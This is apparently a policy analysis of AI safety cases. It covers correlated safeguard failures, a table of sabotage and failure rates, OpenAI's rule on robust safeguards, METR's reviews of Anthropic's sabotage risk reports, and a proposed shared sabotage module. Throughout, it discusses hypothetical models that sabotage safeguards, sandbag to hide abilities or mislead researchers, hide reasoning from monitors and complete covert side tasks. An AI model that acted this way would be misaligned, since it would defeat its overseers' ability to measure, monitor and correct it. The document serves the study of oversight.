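| Change | Each safeguard fails | Both fail | Both fail, if wrongly treated as independent |
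|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Halve ordinary failures, from 5% to 2.5% | 7.25% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Halve the chance of sabotage, from 10% to 5% | 7.25% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Make safeguards resist sabotage better, so that they fail 20% of the time instead of 50% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Halving ordinary failures and halving the chance of sabotage would each lower a team's own failure rate to 7.25%, so the two look equally good to either team. But halving the chance of sabotage nearly halves the chance of a double failure, while halving ordinary failures barely reduces it.

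Shared causes make safeguard failures cluster, which slightly lowers the chance that at least one safeguard fails (16.3%, against 18.1% if failures were independent). If biological and cyber disasters are no worse together than apart, clustering doesn't change the expected harm. Clustering matters most when one safeguard is supposed to back up another. If a filter and a monitor protected the same domain, and harm required both to fail, the risk would be three times what a developer who assumed independence had estimated.

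### OpenAI's demand for robust safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to repeating the claim in every safety case. Its rule on undermining safeguards requires the safeguards for any High model to withstand any tampering that testers have found the model can do.

In the example above, this requirement would mainly reduce the 50%, the rate at which safeguards fail under sabotage. Much of Anthropic's argument is about the 10%, the chance that sabotage happens, though Claims 5 and 6 are also about safeguards. Reducing the 50% has an advantage for a safety case because testers can attack a safeguard and see whether it holds, while it is much harder to show that a model will never attempt sabotage.

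But the rule can't cover an ability that a model has hidden, so OpenAI also needs something like Claim 1. Its framework has no single place for that claim, though the rule on sandbagging covers part of it.

Repeating the same analysis also becomes impractical as the number of cases grows. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Its staff could hardly investigate whether the same model hides its abilities from scratch for each job. They would have to reuse an earlier answer, which would amount to a shared module.

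### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments with access to non-public material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and found the evidence clear and reasonably complete. Its final list had 12 objections, three of them significant, compared with 23 for an earlier draft. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier objections.

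METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought this was weak evidence about simpler thoughts. A model might not need to write anything down to recognise a test or to favour a misaligned goal. METR therefore thought Anthropic might be overconfident about the model's inclinations and how reliably monitoring would work. It still considered such "instinctual" misalignment unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

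Two of METR's smaller objections matter more for the other domains than they did for sabotage. Anthropic had argued that a model would gain little by sandbagging (pretending to be weak), since people give weak models less access and so fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that a misaligned model might want to avoid drawing attention to its abilities, or to mislead researchers about how quickly models were improving, while it waited for a better opportunity. Anthropic had also argued that training Opus 4 to perform better would make sandbagging difficult. METR wanted more detail, because training that focused on short tasks might not prevent sandbagging on long ones. These objections were minor in the sabotage case because several other arguments pointed to low risk, but they would be central to a biology case that depended on a low test score.

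The conclusion relied partly on undisclosed evidence. Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft of its internal reviewers' assessment and sample data from its alignment tests. It also answered questions in writing and in interviews, including about how it had checked its monitors and about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the model. METR said only two sets of redacted details affected its assessment: an estimate of how much more computation had gone into training Opus 4, adjusted for better methods, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1, so an outsider can't fully check that part. METR thought Anthropic's reasons for the redactions, preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets, were justified on balance.

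METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines of the later one. In the March version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would improve some parts. METR again worked from an unredacted copy and other materials Anthropic supplied.

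METR was much more critical of the February argument that the risk from automated research was very low, which relied heavily on the survey of 16 staff. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The risk could still have been very low, even though METR found the argument for it inadequate.

METR could make this criticism because Anthropic had published a separate argument about automated research. But research ability and sabotage risk are not independent. METR's review of the research chapter used some non-public information it had received for an earlier review. Anthropic's sabotage case for Opus 4.6 also relied partly on the model's limits in long software tasks, so weak evidence about research ability could weaken that case too. The effect may be modest, because a model could be capable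 of sabotage while far from automating research, or could be close to automating research but bad at hiding what it does.

A safety case can also become circular. Anthropic argues that sabotage is unlikely partly because the model's abilities are limited. It knows about those limits from tests, which are reliable only if the model didn't sandbag. If Anthropic trusts the tests because sabotage is unlikely, it assumes what it is trying to show. Its arguments that sandbagging would be difficult and pointless are meant to avoid this circularity, but METR had doubts about both in 2025. A developer that wrote its safety cases separately could easily miss the problem, because each one might look sound by itself.

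Undisclosed evidence has remained an issue. In November 2026, METR published a further assessment, on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish then wrote that "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. A shared module would make the trade-off between confidentiality and outside checking more difficult, because every case that cited the module would also depend on evidence that outsiders couldn't see.

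### The problem of a single point of failure

One objection to a shared module is that a single mistake could invalidate every case that cites it. If each domain's team investigated sabotage separately, a mistake by one team might affect only that team's domain.

However, the dependence exists whether or not a developer writes it down. If a model can fool its overseers, it may be able to do so in biology, cyberattacks and automated research, and writing separate documents would not prevent that. The two safeguards in the example fail together 2.7% of the time under all three structures. The structure only affects whether the developer knows that the figure is 2.7% rather than 0.9%.

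This reply only partly answers the objection. Once a company has an official answer on sabotage, its other teams may stop looking. Separate teams might also find different flaws if they used different methods and didn't all rely on the same Claude model to read their transcripts. So a shared module works best if each domain keeps some protection that would still work if the module were wrong. For example, the biology team could retrain the model to bring out hidden knowledge, or use filters that no model has permission to change. In the table, stronger protection of this kind lowers the chance of a double failure from 2.7% to 0.6%. OpenAI's requirement for robust safeguards has the same aim, and a developer could apply it to every case that cites the module.

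METR also recommended in 2025 that Anthropic specify which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would change the conclusion. Anthropic has partly done this for misalignment by acknowledging how much depends on Claim 1. Its account of a later model, Mythos 5.1, shows why the other domains need it too. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging by that model, but also that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks. With a shared module, such a result would prompt the company to recheck its weapons and automated research cases as well as its misalignment case.
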